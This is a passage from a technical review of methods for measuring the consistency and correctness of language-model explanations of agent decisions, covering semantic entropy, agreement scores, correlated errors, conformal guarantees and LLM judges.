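Using a language model to do the sorting also introduces variation. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a model repeated each of 200 evaluations five times with identical prompts. On average, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common verdict. This figure is less impressive if there are only two possible verdicts, because the most common one then accounts for at least three of every five runs. People should therefore check a sample of the forms by hand.

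### Three scores

Once the explanations are in groups, let n₁, n₂ and so on be the number in each group, and N the total.

**Majority share** is the size of the largest group divided by N:

M = max(nₖ) / N

**Pairwise agreement** is the proportion of pairs that say the same thing:

A = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

**Semantic entropy** is the entropy introduced earlier, calculated over groups of explanations with the same meaning. In its simplest form, it uses the share of explanations in each group:

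H = −Σ (nₖ/N) ln(nₖ/N)

Suppose that nine of ten explanations name Rescue and one names Search. Ten explanations form 45 pairs, and 36 of these consist of two Rescue explanations, so pairwise agreement is 36/45, or 0.80. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325 nats. Other splits give these results:

| How ten explanations divide | Majority share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) |
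|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.325 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.611 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.693 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.030 |
| All different | 0.10 | 0 | 2.303 |

Majority share is the easiest measure to understand, but it ignores how the minority divides, so it is the same for the fourth and fifth rows. Pairwise agreement for an even split is 0.44 rather than 0.50 because each explanation matches only four of the other nine. Entropy's upper limit can grow with the number of meanings, so 0.693 is the maximum for two strategies but would be fairly low for 20 rooms.

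Tanneru and colleagues measure how typical an original explanation is by comparing each new explanation with it, rather than comparing all pairs. This is useful when a person has read one explanation and wants to know whether to expect the same from another sample. In the nine-to-one case, the score is 8/9 if the original names Rescue and 0 if it names Search. Averaged over all ten originals, the score is 0.80, the same as pairwise agreement.

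### Semantic entropy in practice

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to catch wrong answers to factual questions. Ordinary entropy works on exact wordings, so it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers and makes a model that knows the capital of France look uncertain. Their method groups the answers by meaning first:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
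2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare each further answer with one member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other in the context of the question, add the answer to that cluster. If it fits none, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute the entropy.

The full formula is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

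where x is the prompt and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. The probability of an answer comes from the probabilities of its tokens. Multiplying them would penalise long answers, so Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. If the provider of a model doesn't reveal these probabilities, one can use the share of answers in each cluster, nₖ/N, which gives the simple formula above. This count-based version did about as well in their tests.

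They tested the method on 30 combinations of five question sets and six open models. Like Ling and colleagues, they measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687.

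Semantic entropy detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, though only the random draw had changed. The researchers say the method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently, such as those caused by false training data or systematic faults in its reasoning. If GPT-4's preference for Rescue led it to name that motive in all ten samples, the entropy would be zero whether or not the agent was following Rescue.

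Longer texts need an extra stage because two versions may agree on only some of their claims. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Errors came mainly from questions that missed the point of the claim.

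An explanation of an agent's decision also combines several claims, but the important questions are always the same: what the agent's strategy is, what kind of thing it is seeking, and where it is going. Writing these questions once, rather than for each explanation, could avoid most of that error.

### Comparing chains of reasoning

Two explanations can give the same motive for different reasons. For the motive Rescue, one might be based on the rubble in (2, 1) and another on the false claim that every room has been explored. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning as well as the motive by turning each explanation into a graph.

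The model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer, then answers them. After seeing a few examples, it arranges the results into a graph. The nodes are the original question, the intermediate answers and the final answer. The edges are the sub-questions that lead from one node to the next. For the engineer, the sub-question "Which nearby rooms contain rubble?" might lead to the node "Room (2, 1)". Repeating the process gives a set of graphs for the same question.

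To compare two graphs, the method finds the cheapest way of turning one into the other:

- Replacing a node or edge with its counterpart costs 1 − cos(a, b), where a and b are their embeddings.
- Deleting one that has no counterpart costs 1 minus its average similarity to the other nodes or edges in its own graph. Removing a step that repeats another is therefore cheap, and removing a distinctive one is expensive.

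A matching algorithm pairs the parts to minimize their total mismatch, the graph edit distance. The uncertainty score is the variance of the distances between all the graphs.

Variance is an odd choice here, because it measures how much the distances differ from each other and not how large they are. Suppose, for simplicity, that the distance is 0 between two graphs that agree and 1 between two that don't. Ten graphs then give these results over the 45 pairs:

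| How ten graphs divide | Average distance | Variance of the distances |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| All different | 1.00 | 0 |

Complete disagreement gets the same variance as complete agreement. Real distances are never this uniform, but the average distance would be a safer score.

Da and colleagues tested whether models' explanations of their own answers were less faithful when uncertainty was higher. They compared the graph method with four others, using five models on maths problems and yes-or-no questions. The graph method had the strongest correlation in the expected direction in six of the ten combinations of model and question type. On the maths problems, its correlation was −0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B but 0.12, in the wrong direction, for the small model Phi-4. The researchers think the method suits models that follow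 instructions well, because weaker models often failed to produce a valid graph.

The comparison of individual steps also uses embeddings, so a graph that ends in "it prioritizes exploring over removing rubble" may be very close to one that ends with those priorities reversed. For explanations of agents, it would make sense to extract the intent separately and use the graphs only to compare the steps leading to it.

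### How many samples

Ten samples are usual, and some studies use five. Either number can easily produce unanimous agreement by chance. If an explainer names Rescue with probability p, all N samples will name it with probability pᴺ:

| True share that name Rescue | All of 5 samples do | All of 10 samples do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

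If 70% of a model's explanations would give the same motive, about one in six batches of five samples would be unanimous. After ten unanimous samples, the true share could plausibly be as low as 74%, the 95% lower limit. Ruling out a share below 95% takes 59 unanimous samples. If nine of ten samples agree, the exact 95% interval for the true share runs from 55% to nearly 100%.

Small samples also bias some scores. If an explainer names Search and Rescue equally often, few batches of ten will split five to five. Over many batches, majority share would average 0.62 instead of 0.50, and entropy 0.64 nats instead of 0.693, so both would make the explainer look more consistent than it is. Pairwise agreement would average 0.50, which is the probability that two new explanations agree, so it is the best of the three for small batches. *SENECA* (2026) points out that, in general, no estimate of entropy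 is correct on average.

The error in entropy grows when there are many possible meanings, because a small sample misses the rare ones. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a remedy from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to see from the number they have seen only once. If k meanings appear in N samples and f₁ of them appear only once, the estimated total is

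kN / (N − f₁)

Suppose ten explanations name four different rooms, two of them only once. The estimated total is 4 × 10 / (10 − 2), or five rooms, so there is probably one more that the explainer would name if asked again. McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with another estimate to correct the entropy from ten samples, then compared the results with a more accurate measurement from 100 samples. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 31% to 64% in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

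Tanneru and colleagues found that their average agreement score hardly changed with the number of samples. This is expected, because chance errors largely cancel out in an average over many questions. Five samples may still be too few to judge a single decision.

### Stating the level

A score for agreement also has to specify what the explanations agree on. Suppose that ten explanations of the engineer's step east all say it is exploring, but four have it heading for (3, 0), three for (3, 1), two for (2, 3) and one for (3, 4):

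| Level | Majority share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy (Search) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Category (an unexplored room) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goal (which room) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.280 |

The last row is the relevant one for a human partner who wants to know which room the engineer will enter. Someone who saw only the first row would think that question was settled.

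This pattern is likely in practice. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 decision paths for ambiguous Search states, it usually identified the strategy but named the right goal in only 35% of cases. This figure measures accuracy rather than agreement, but a model that has to guess the goal will probably guess differently from one sample to the next.

Explanations can also agree on the goal but disagree on the strategy. For example, all ten might give the engineer's goal as clearing the rubble in (2, 1), while five add that the engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds it (Rescue) and the other five add that it has finished exploring (Search).

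Methods that compare whole texts implicitly set the level of detail at which explanations must agree. Strict mutual entailment would separate the ten explanations into four clusters, one for each room in the table, and give an entropy of at least 1.280 nats, even though all ten name the same strategy.

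## Whether agreement shows that an explanation is right

The usual argument for trusting agreement is that a question has many possible wrong answers but only one right one. If an explainer sometimes misreads the record, its mistakes should point to different rooms, while its correct readings should all point to the same one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes this as the logic behind self-consistency, a widely used method that samples a model several times and returns the most common answer.

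The argument depends on how the errors fall. Suppose each explanation of a decision has a 40% chance of naming the right room. The other 60% could scatter evenly over six wrong rooms, or it could all go to one wrong room. If every sample in a batch names the same room, the probability that it is the right one is:

| Number of samples, all naming the same room | Errors scatter over six rooms | Errors all name one room |
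|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 91% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2% |

If wrong explanations tend to differ from one another, three matching samples are already good evidence that the explanation is right, but if wrong explanations tend to be the same, each further match makes the explanation less likely to be right. A unanimous batch looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one applies.

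### What more samples can change

Repeated sampling estimates P(y | x, M), the probability that model M names motive y when it receives prompt x, which includes the record and the examples. If the true probability of "Rescue" is 0.6, the standard error of the estimate with N samples is √(0.6 × 0.4 / N), or about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.015 with a thousand. More samples make the estimate more precise, but it measures only how likely the explainer is to name a motive, not whether that was the agent's real motive.

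A majority vote strengthens this preference. Suppose there are two possible motives and the explainer names the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 11 samples is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples 98% of the time. If the explainer names the right one only 40% of the time, these figures become 25% and 2%. More samples remove the noise, which helps if the explainer leans towards the right motive. If it leans towards the wrong one, its right answers came only from noise, so removing the noise makes the majority less accurate.

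### Perfect agreement and 50% accuracy

If an agent follows Search in 50 of 100 ambiguous states and Rescue in the other 50, and the explainer names Rescue every time, agreement is 1.0 in every state but accuracy is 0.5. With the same explanations, accuracy would be 0.9 if the agent followed Rescue in 90 of the states and 0 if it followed Rescue in none, while agreement would stay at 1.0.

Here, agreement does not even rank right explanations above wrong ones. The ranking test from the previous section measures how often a wrong explanation has lower agreement than a right one, with ties counting as half. All 2,500 pairs are ties, so the score is 50%, the same as guessing. Any cut-off for agreement would accept all 100 explanations or none.

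Small changes to the explainer can make agreement very useful or actively misleading. In each of these invented cases, the explainer gives ten explanations per state and the majority always names Rescue, so the majority is right half the time:

| Samples naming Rescue in Rescue states | Samples naming Rescue in Search states | Pairwise agreement when right | Pairwise agreement when wrong | Ranking score |
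|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0% |

In the second row, a little uncertainty in the Search states is enough to identify every error. In the third row, the explainer's answers are most consistent when they are wrong.

It is unclear which row is closest to GPT-4. Without a decision path, it named Search in none of the ambiguous Search states, which suggests high agreement on a wrong answer. In the ambiguous Rescue states with no record, it was right in 14 of 20 cases, as expected from single samples in the third row. But an explainer that was always right in 14 states and always wrong in the other six would get the same score. Zhang and colleagues report no agreement scores, so any link between their results and agreement is an inference. Sampling ten explanations in each of these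 states would show which row is closest.

No published study seems to have tested whether agreement predicts correct explanations of another agent's decisions. Almost all the evidence comes from models that answer questions.

### Models that explain their own answers

Tanneru and colleagues ran the closest test, asking whether a model's more consistent explanations are also more faithful and more often accompany correct answers. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets. GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv contain maths word problems. StrategyQA and Sports Understanding test common sense, the first with yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer and the second with sentences about sport that the model must judge as plausible or not. The models, InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, explained their own answers, either in numbered steps or by listing the most important words in the question.

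The researchers first asked the models to rate their confidence in their explanations from 0 to 100%. The average was 94.46%, and most scores were close to 100%. Scores this similar can't help a reader decide which explanations to trust.

They then measured consistency, using reworded questions and repeated sampling as described earlier. The score for step-by-step explanations is

UNC = (1/N) Σ agreement(eᵢ, e₀)

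where e₀ is the original explanation, e₁ to e_N are the new ones, and "agreement" is the step-matching score from the previous section. Two steps match if a separate model judges that they entail each other. For lists of words, agreement is the share of the top three words that have the same rank in both lists. Tanneru and colleagues call UNC "uncertainty", although it goes up when explanations agree more. A UNC of 1 means that the explanations agree completely.

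When an explanation is a list of the important words in a question, one test of its faithfulness is to replace those words with synonyms and check whether the synonyms take their places in the new list. For step-by-step explanations, the test is to cut the reasoning short after each step and have the model answer from what is left. If the model often gives the same answer anyway, the later steps probably did not produce that answer, and the explanation counts as less faithful.

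With InstructGPT, datasets with more consistent explanations tended to have more faithful ones. This held for the word lists, and for four of the five datasets with step-by-step explanations. Tanneru and colleagues suggest that consistency could be used to test faithfulness. But each correlation is based on the averages of five datasets, and with five points a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Another difference between the datasets, such as difficulty, could also affect both measures. A trend across datasets also doesn't show that the more consistent of two explanations in the same dataset is more faithful.

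The evidence on correctness is also mixed. Tanneru and colleagues report that explanations of correct answers were more consistent on average. Their appendix has separate tests for two models, five datasets and both ways of measuring consistency. These are the numbers of significant differences:

| Model | Maths datasets | Common-sense datasets |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

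In all four comparisons on StrategyQA, explanations of wrong answers were slightly more consistent than explanations of right ones. The differences were not statistically significant, though with 100 questions per dataset the tests could have missed small effects. The pattern fits the argument about scattered errors, because a maths problem has countless wrong answers, while a yes-or-no question or a choice between Search and Rescue has only one.

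Another reason the positive results may not carry over to agents is that every sample in these experiments contained a new answer as well as a new explanation. If a model's answer varies between 28 and 6, its reasoning will vary too, so inconsistent explanations partly reflect uncertainty about the answer. An agent's action is already fixed when the explainer receives the record. All ten explanations are about the same step east, so they can't vary for this reason.

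### Stated confidence in newer models

Newer models are still overconfident when asked how confident they are. *FirmCORe* (2026) tests whether models can identify opportunities for companies to work together. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, labelled 90.2% of its answers in Chinese as "High" confidence, and 31.9% of those were wrong. The newer Qwen3.7-Plus got 39.6% of its high-confidence answers wrong.

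Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared stated confidence with agreement on 50 graduate-level science questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21. With so few questions, this difference could easily be due to chance. On competition maths problems, the model's stated confidence was usually unreadable and hardly varied when it could be read.

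Weighting votes by confidence doesn't seem to help much either. Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples that appeared more confident, using eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when it chose a different one, it was right in 56.3% of cases. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the words of the answer, one signal of confidence, predicted a correct answer when the model answered directly but a wrong one when it reasoned first.

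### Errors that models repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives every time. They took the model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

Semantic entropy ranked self-consistent errors above correct answers only 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for other errors. This follows largely from the definition, since semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples and the samples all agree in a self-consistent error. The score can fall below 50% because correct answers sometimes vary a little.

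In their tests on science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling can't detect self-consistent errors, so it may miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Models that reason before they answer also tend to repeat their errors. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. The study measured C, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match, which is pairwise agreement calculated over the errors alone. In the opening example, the long-run value of C would be 1/6 if the wrong answers were spread evenly over six rooms and 1 if every wrong answer was the same room.

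Turning on reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. In the smaller model, for example, C rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on maths problems and from 0.650 to 0.771 on four-option science questions. The models made errors on different problems with reasoning on than with it off, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems they often got wrong in both modes. C still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

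A reasoning model is wrong less often, but when it is wrong, its samples are more likely to be wrong in the same way. With reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on the main maths problems voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy both with and without reasoning.

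Ding measured how much this matters to someone who accepts an answer whenever the samples agree. In a university course, 53 people collected 50 samples for each question they tested, from three versions of GPT-4.1. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question type, but it was never higher than 0.59. These are the results for the science questions, with the last column calculated from Ding's figures:

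| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Share of all the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | about 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | about 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | about 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 71% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. A rule that accepted any answer with at least 80% agreement would have let through about seven in ten of GPT-4.1's errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier research had not measured this share.

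Models sometimes repeat an error even when the prompt is reworded. Each person in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, yet for 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement to everyone who asked. On average, two or three people tested each question, and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. In *FirmCORe*, models gave the same wrong answer to the Chinese version of a question and to its translation in 21.5% to 38.8% of cases.

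Changing the order of the items a model is given can be more revealing. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same content as before in only 35% of questions. Some of its earlier agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. An explainer might similarly favour conditions near the start or end of a decision path. All the conditions on a path hold at once, so one can shuffle them without changing the record's meaning and check whether the explanation changes.

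Agreement can still save effort. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a clear majority emerged, which took 60% fewer samples and produced the same error rate. This works because the aim is to find out the model's majority answer, which repeated samples can show.

### Asking other models

Asking other models can correct for one model's preference only if the models make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

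*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one large collection of test results, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with the 12.7% expected by chance. In another, the average was 60%. Errors tended to be more similar when the models came from the same developer or were more accurate. Replacing a panel of weak models with strong ones may therefore improve the individual explanations but make their agreement less informative.

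*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that chose a wrong answer chose the same one 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Ding's smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models suggests the same thing. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which was not significantly above chance.

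Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This count is stricter because the second model also had to repeat the error every time. Their questions were also open-ended, which allowed many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test does.

For an agent, this suggests that a second model may be more useful for checking the goal than the strategy, because there are 20 rooms but only a few strategies. Several models could still wrongly choose the same room because it has visible rubble, just as they might choose the same plausible wrong option in an exam.

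Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine both kinds of disagreement in one score. They calculate two averages:

- S_within, the similarity between pairs of answers from the model they are checking.
- S_across, the similarity between its answers and those of other models.

The model's disagreement with itself is 1 − S_within, and its additional disagreement with the others is S_within − S_across. Their sum, 1 − S_across, is the total uncertainty.

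Suppose an explainer always names Rescue as the strategy behind the engineer's step east. Of three other models, one always names Rescue and two always name Search. If similarity is 1 for the same strategy and 0 for different ones, S_within is 1 and S_across is 1/3. The explainer's disagreement with itself is zero, but its total uncertainty is 0.67, which would alert a reader to the problem. If all three other models had named Rescue, the total would be zero.

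Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summaries. They kept the total number of samples at ten. Total uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better than self-disagreement did on every task, by up to 15 percentage points in the ranking score. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the wrong ones showed clearly more disagreement with other models than the right ones did.

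The method worked best when questions had one correct answer. It worked much less well on summaries, because models can write different but equally good ones. It also fails if all the models have learned the same bias, and other models may well share GPT-4's default to Rescue.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee in place of a score. Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, apply a form of conformal prediction, the calibration method described earlier, to medical questions. Their "explanation" is a set of words from the question, so the method doesn't deal with free text. Human annotators had marked the words they considered essential in some of the questions, and the method uses these as the correct explanation, E\*:

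1. The model gives each word in a question an importance score between 0 and 1.
2. For a setting λ, the set C contains every word with a score of at least 1 − λ. A higher λ lets in more words.
3. The loss is the share of the annotators' words that the set misses, 1 − |E\* ∩ C| / |E\*|.
4. On n questions with known answers, the method finds the smallest λ for which the average loss is at most α − (1 − α)/n. Here α is the loss the user is willing to accept.
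5. It uses this λ for new questions.

If the user accepts a loss of 0.2 and has 100 calibration questions, the average loss on those questions must be at most 0.192. The expected loss on a new question is then guaranteed to be at most 0.2, so the set will contain at least 80% of the annotators' words on average.

The guarantee holds however bad the importance scores are, though with useless scores the method would have to include more words to reach the same coverage. But it requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new question comes from the same kind of source as the others. Li and Huai also provide a version for noisy questions, which holds when a limited number of words are replaced by synonyms.

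Their experiments used fairly loose targets. With GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, they set α to 0.45 and 0.8, which guarantees that the sets include only 55% and 20% of the annotators' words on average. At the stricter setting, Gemini's sets for one dataset contained about three words.

The guarantee is an average over questions, so a method could find every word that human annotators would have chosen in most questions and none in the rest. It means only that the set will include most of those words, whether or not the model relied on them, so it doesn't make an explanation true or faithful.

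One could apply the same method to the conditions on a decision path if an expert marked the relevant ones. But the expert in Zhang and colleagues' study cited rubble to explain a Search agent's move. If the calibration examples had this bias, the method would guarantee that the explanations reproduce it.

If the agents' goals are known, the calibration could use their real motives instead. An explainer that always gave Rescue a probability of 1 would then have to list both behaviours in every ambiguous state to reach 90% coverage. Its explanations would be less informative, but they wouldn't overstate what it can tell about the motive. However, an explainer calibrated mostly on Rescue agents could reach that coverage without ever listing Search, and would then miss the right motive whenever someone used it on a Search agent.

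### When different explanations are all correct

Explanations that disagree can both be right, because an action can have several causes. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding these causes in agents that plan with a Markov decision process. The method represents the agent's calculation as a graph of which quantities influence which others, then determines what would have happened if some of those quantities had been different.

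In their definition, a fact is a cause of an action if two conditions hold, apart from both having occurred. Under some setting of the other facts, changing this fact would have changed the action. And under that same setting, leaving the fact as it is would have kept the action the same. The facts that have to change first are called the witness set, W, and the responsibility of the cause is

ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

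Suppose an engineer's policy is to go east if (3, 0) is unexplored or if there is rubble in (3, 1), and both are true. Changing either fact alone would not have stopped the engineer from going east, so a test that changes one fact at a time would identify neither as a cause. But without the rubble, exploring the room would have stopped the engineer, so the unexplored room is a cause with a witness set of one fact and a responsibility of 1/2. The same is true of the rubble.

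If five of ten explanations cite the unexplored room and five cite the rubble, pairwise agreement is only 0.44. Yet none of the ten is false, because each cites a real cause. An explanation that cited both causes would be better.

Explanations can also differ because they refer to different parts of the decision. Nashed and colleagues' method can be used to find causes among the facts of the current state, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the values of future states. An engineer might go east because there is rubble there, because clearing rubble earns a reward, and because rubble does not block the way. These three explanations are compatible, but a strict test of mutual entailment would count them as complete disagreement.

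The method requires access to the agent's decision model or an approximation of it, so an explainer with only a decision path can't use the method to check which causes are real. But the distinction is useful when counting disagreements, because only motives that exclude each other should count as conflicting.

When motives do exclude each other, as Search and Rescue do, disagreement limits how many explanations can be right. If six of ten explanations name Rescue and four name Search, at most six can be right. In general, the share of correct explanations can't be higher than the share that name the most common motive. There is no lower limit, because all six could be wrong, and so could all ten in a unanimous batch.

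## Checks that do not depend on the explainer

An explainer can repeat the same error in every sample, so checking its explanations requires the correct answer, or at least some evidence about it, from another source. Researchers have used the agent's known goal, its next action, a simulator, and a mathematical model of the environment. These checks test different parts of an explanation, and some depend on a language model more than they seem to.

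### Grading against a known intent

The most direct check compares the intent given in an explanation with the agent's actual intent. Zhang and colleagues knew the actual intent because they had written the agents' policies by hand. For each decision, a program took the agent's strategy and target from the policy and inserted them into a template, producing a correct explanation to serve as ground truth.

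Scoring explanations by hand is slow, so for their larger comparison they had GPT-4o rank them:

1. They took one decision and the three explanations that a language model had written for it: one with a decision path, one with state-action samples and one with no record.
2. They gave GPT-4o the ground truth, one criterion, and the three explanations in random order.
3. GPT-4o ranked the explanations from best to worst.
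4. Over 100 decisions, a program counted how often each kind of prompt came first.

In search and rescue, the criteria were strategy, category, goal, correctness (whether the facts match the ground truth) and informativeness (whether the explanation includes the relevant facts).

GPT-4o has to rank one of the three explanations first for strategy even if all three wrongly name Rescue for a Search agent. The results therefore show which kind of prompt worked best, but not how many explanations were right.

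These rankings also can't be used to compare language models. In BabyAI, path-based explanations ranked first for correctness in 80% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 43% with GPT-4. GPT-4's figure may be lower because its explanations without paths were better and therefore harder to outrank, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-3.5 made better use of paths.

The correctness criterion is also lenient, because it allows additional information that doesn't contradict the ground truth. Suppose the ground truth is that the engineer is exploring and heading to (3, 0). An explanation could add an invented victim in (1, 4) without contradicting this, so GPT-4o could apply the criterion properly and still grade the explanation as correct. Catching the error requires a separate comparison with the full state.

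Even a good score on hand-written agents is only indirect evidence about explanations of trained ones.

### How good language models are as judges

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez et al., 2025) compared language-model judges with human experts. Seven language models explained the decisions of trained agents in Lunar Lander and in Cartpole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced. The record of each decision contained the state, the action and feature attributions, which are numbers calculated from the agent's network to estimate how much each feature of the state contributed to the choice.

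The experts gave each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points on two scales:

- Soundness is whether the explanation gets the effects of the action right and connects them to the goal of the game.
- Fidelity is whether it cites the features with the highest attributions. An explanation with no points for soundness also gets none for fidelity.

Soundness measures how well the explanation matches the mechanics of the game, and fidelity measures how well it matches the record. Neither scale measures whether the explanation correctly identifies the agent's intent, since a trained network has no written goal to compare it with.

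The study tested three ways of producing explanations. With plain prompting, the model reasoned step by step and answered once. With search, it repeatedly criticised and rewrote its explanation, scored the versions and returned the best one. With fine-tuning, it received further training on 500 examples per game, which another model, o1-preview, had written and the researchers had checked. These are some of the average soundness scores in Lunar Lander:

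| Model | Prompting | Search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Search helped Llama 3.1 70B much more when a stronger model did the scoring. Soundness rose from 1.22 to 1.90 with DeepSeek-R1 as the scorer, but only to 1.27 with DeepSeek-R1 as the critic alone, because Llama still chose among its own explanations and often failed to pick the best one.

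GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 then scored 198 Lunar Lander explanations by majority vote. Their verdicts on soundness matched the experts' in 76.3% of cases, which Belouadah and colleagues describe as high agreement. But the experts had given full marks to 148 of the 198 explanations, so a judge that always gave full marks would have matched them in 74.7% of cases.

The breakdown is more informative:

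| Experts' score for soundness | Explanations | Judges gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (sound) | 148 | 125 (84%) |
| 1 (vague or incomplete) | 12 | 1 (8%) |
| 0 (wrong) | 38 | 25 (66%) |

The judges were clearly better than a rule that always gives full marks, but they still gave full marks to about 18% of the wrong explanations and hardly ever recognised a partly correct one.

Belouadah and colleagues then added explanations into which they had inserted errors. The judges caught 76 of 95 wrong explanations (80%). The researchers attribute the improvement to a more balanced test set, but the share of wrong explanations that a judge catches doesn't depend on how many right ones are in the set. If the 95 include the original 38 and the verdicts on those stayed the same, the judges caught 51 of the 57 inserted errors (89%) but only 66% of the natural ones. The inserted errors were probably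 easier to spot, so a test that relies on them would make a judge look better than it is.

The judges sometimes read too literally, for example by treating "assists rightward movement" as a contradiction of "increases rightward movement". This error largely disappeared when the judge and explainer came from the same model family. The judges also gave full marks to fluent explanations that described one effect precisely and left the others vague.

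Zhang and colleagues' ranking avoids part of this problem. GPT-4o was given the correct intent, and the three explanations in each comparison came from the same model, so a preference for that model's wording should have affected all three. But GPT-4o could still have ranked a vague explanation too high if it contained one precise detail.

### Predicting the next action

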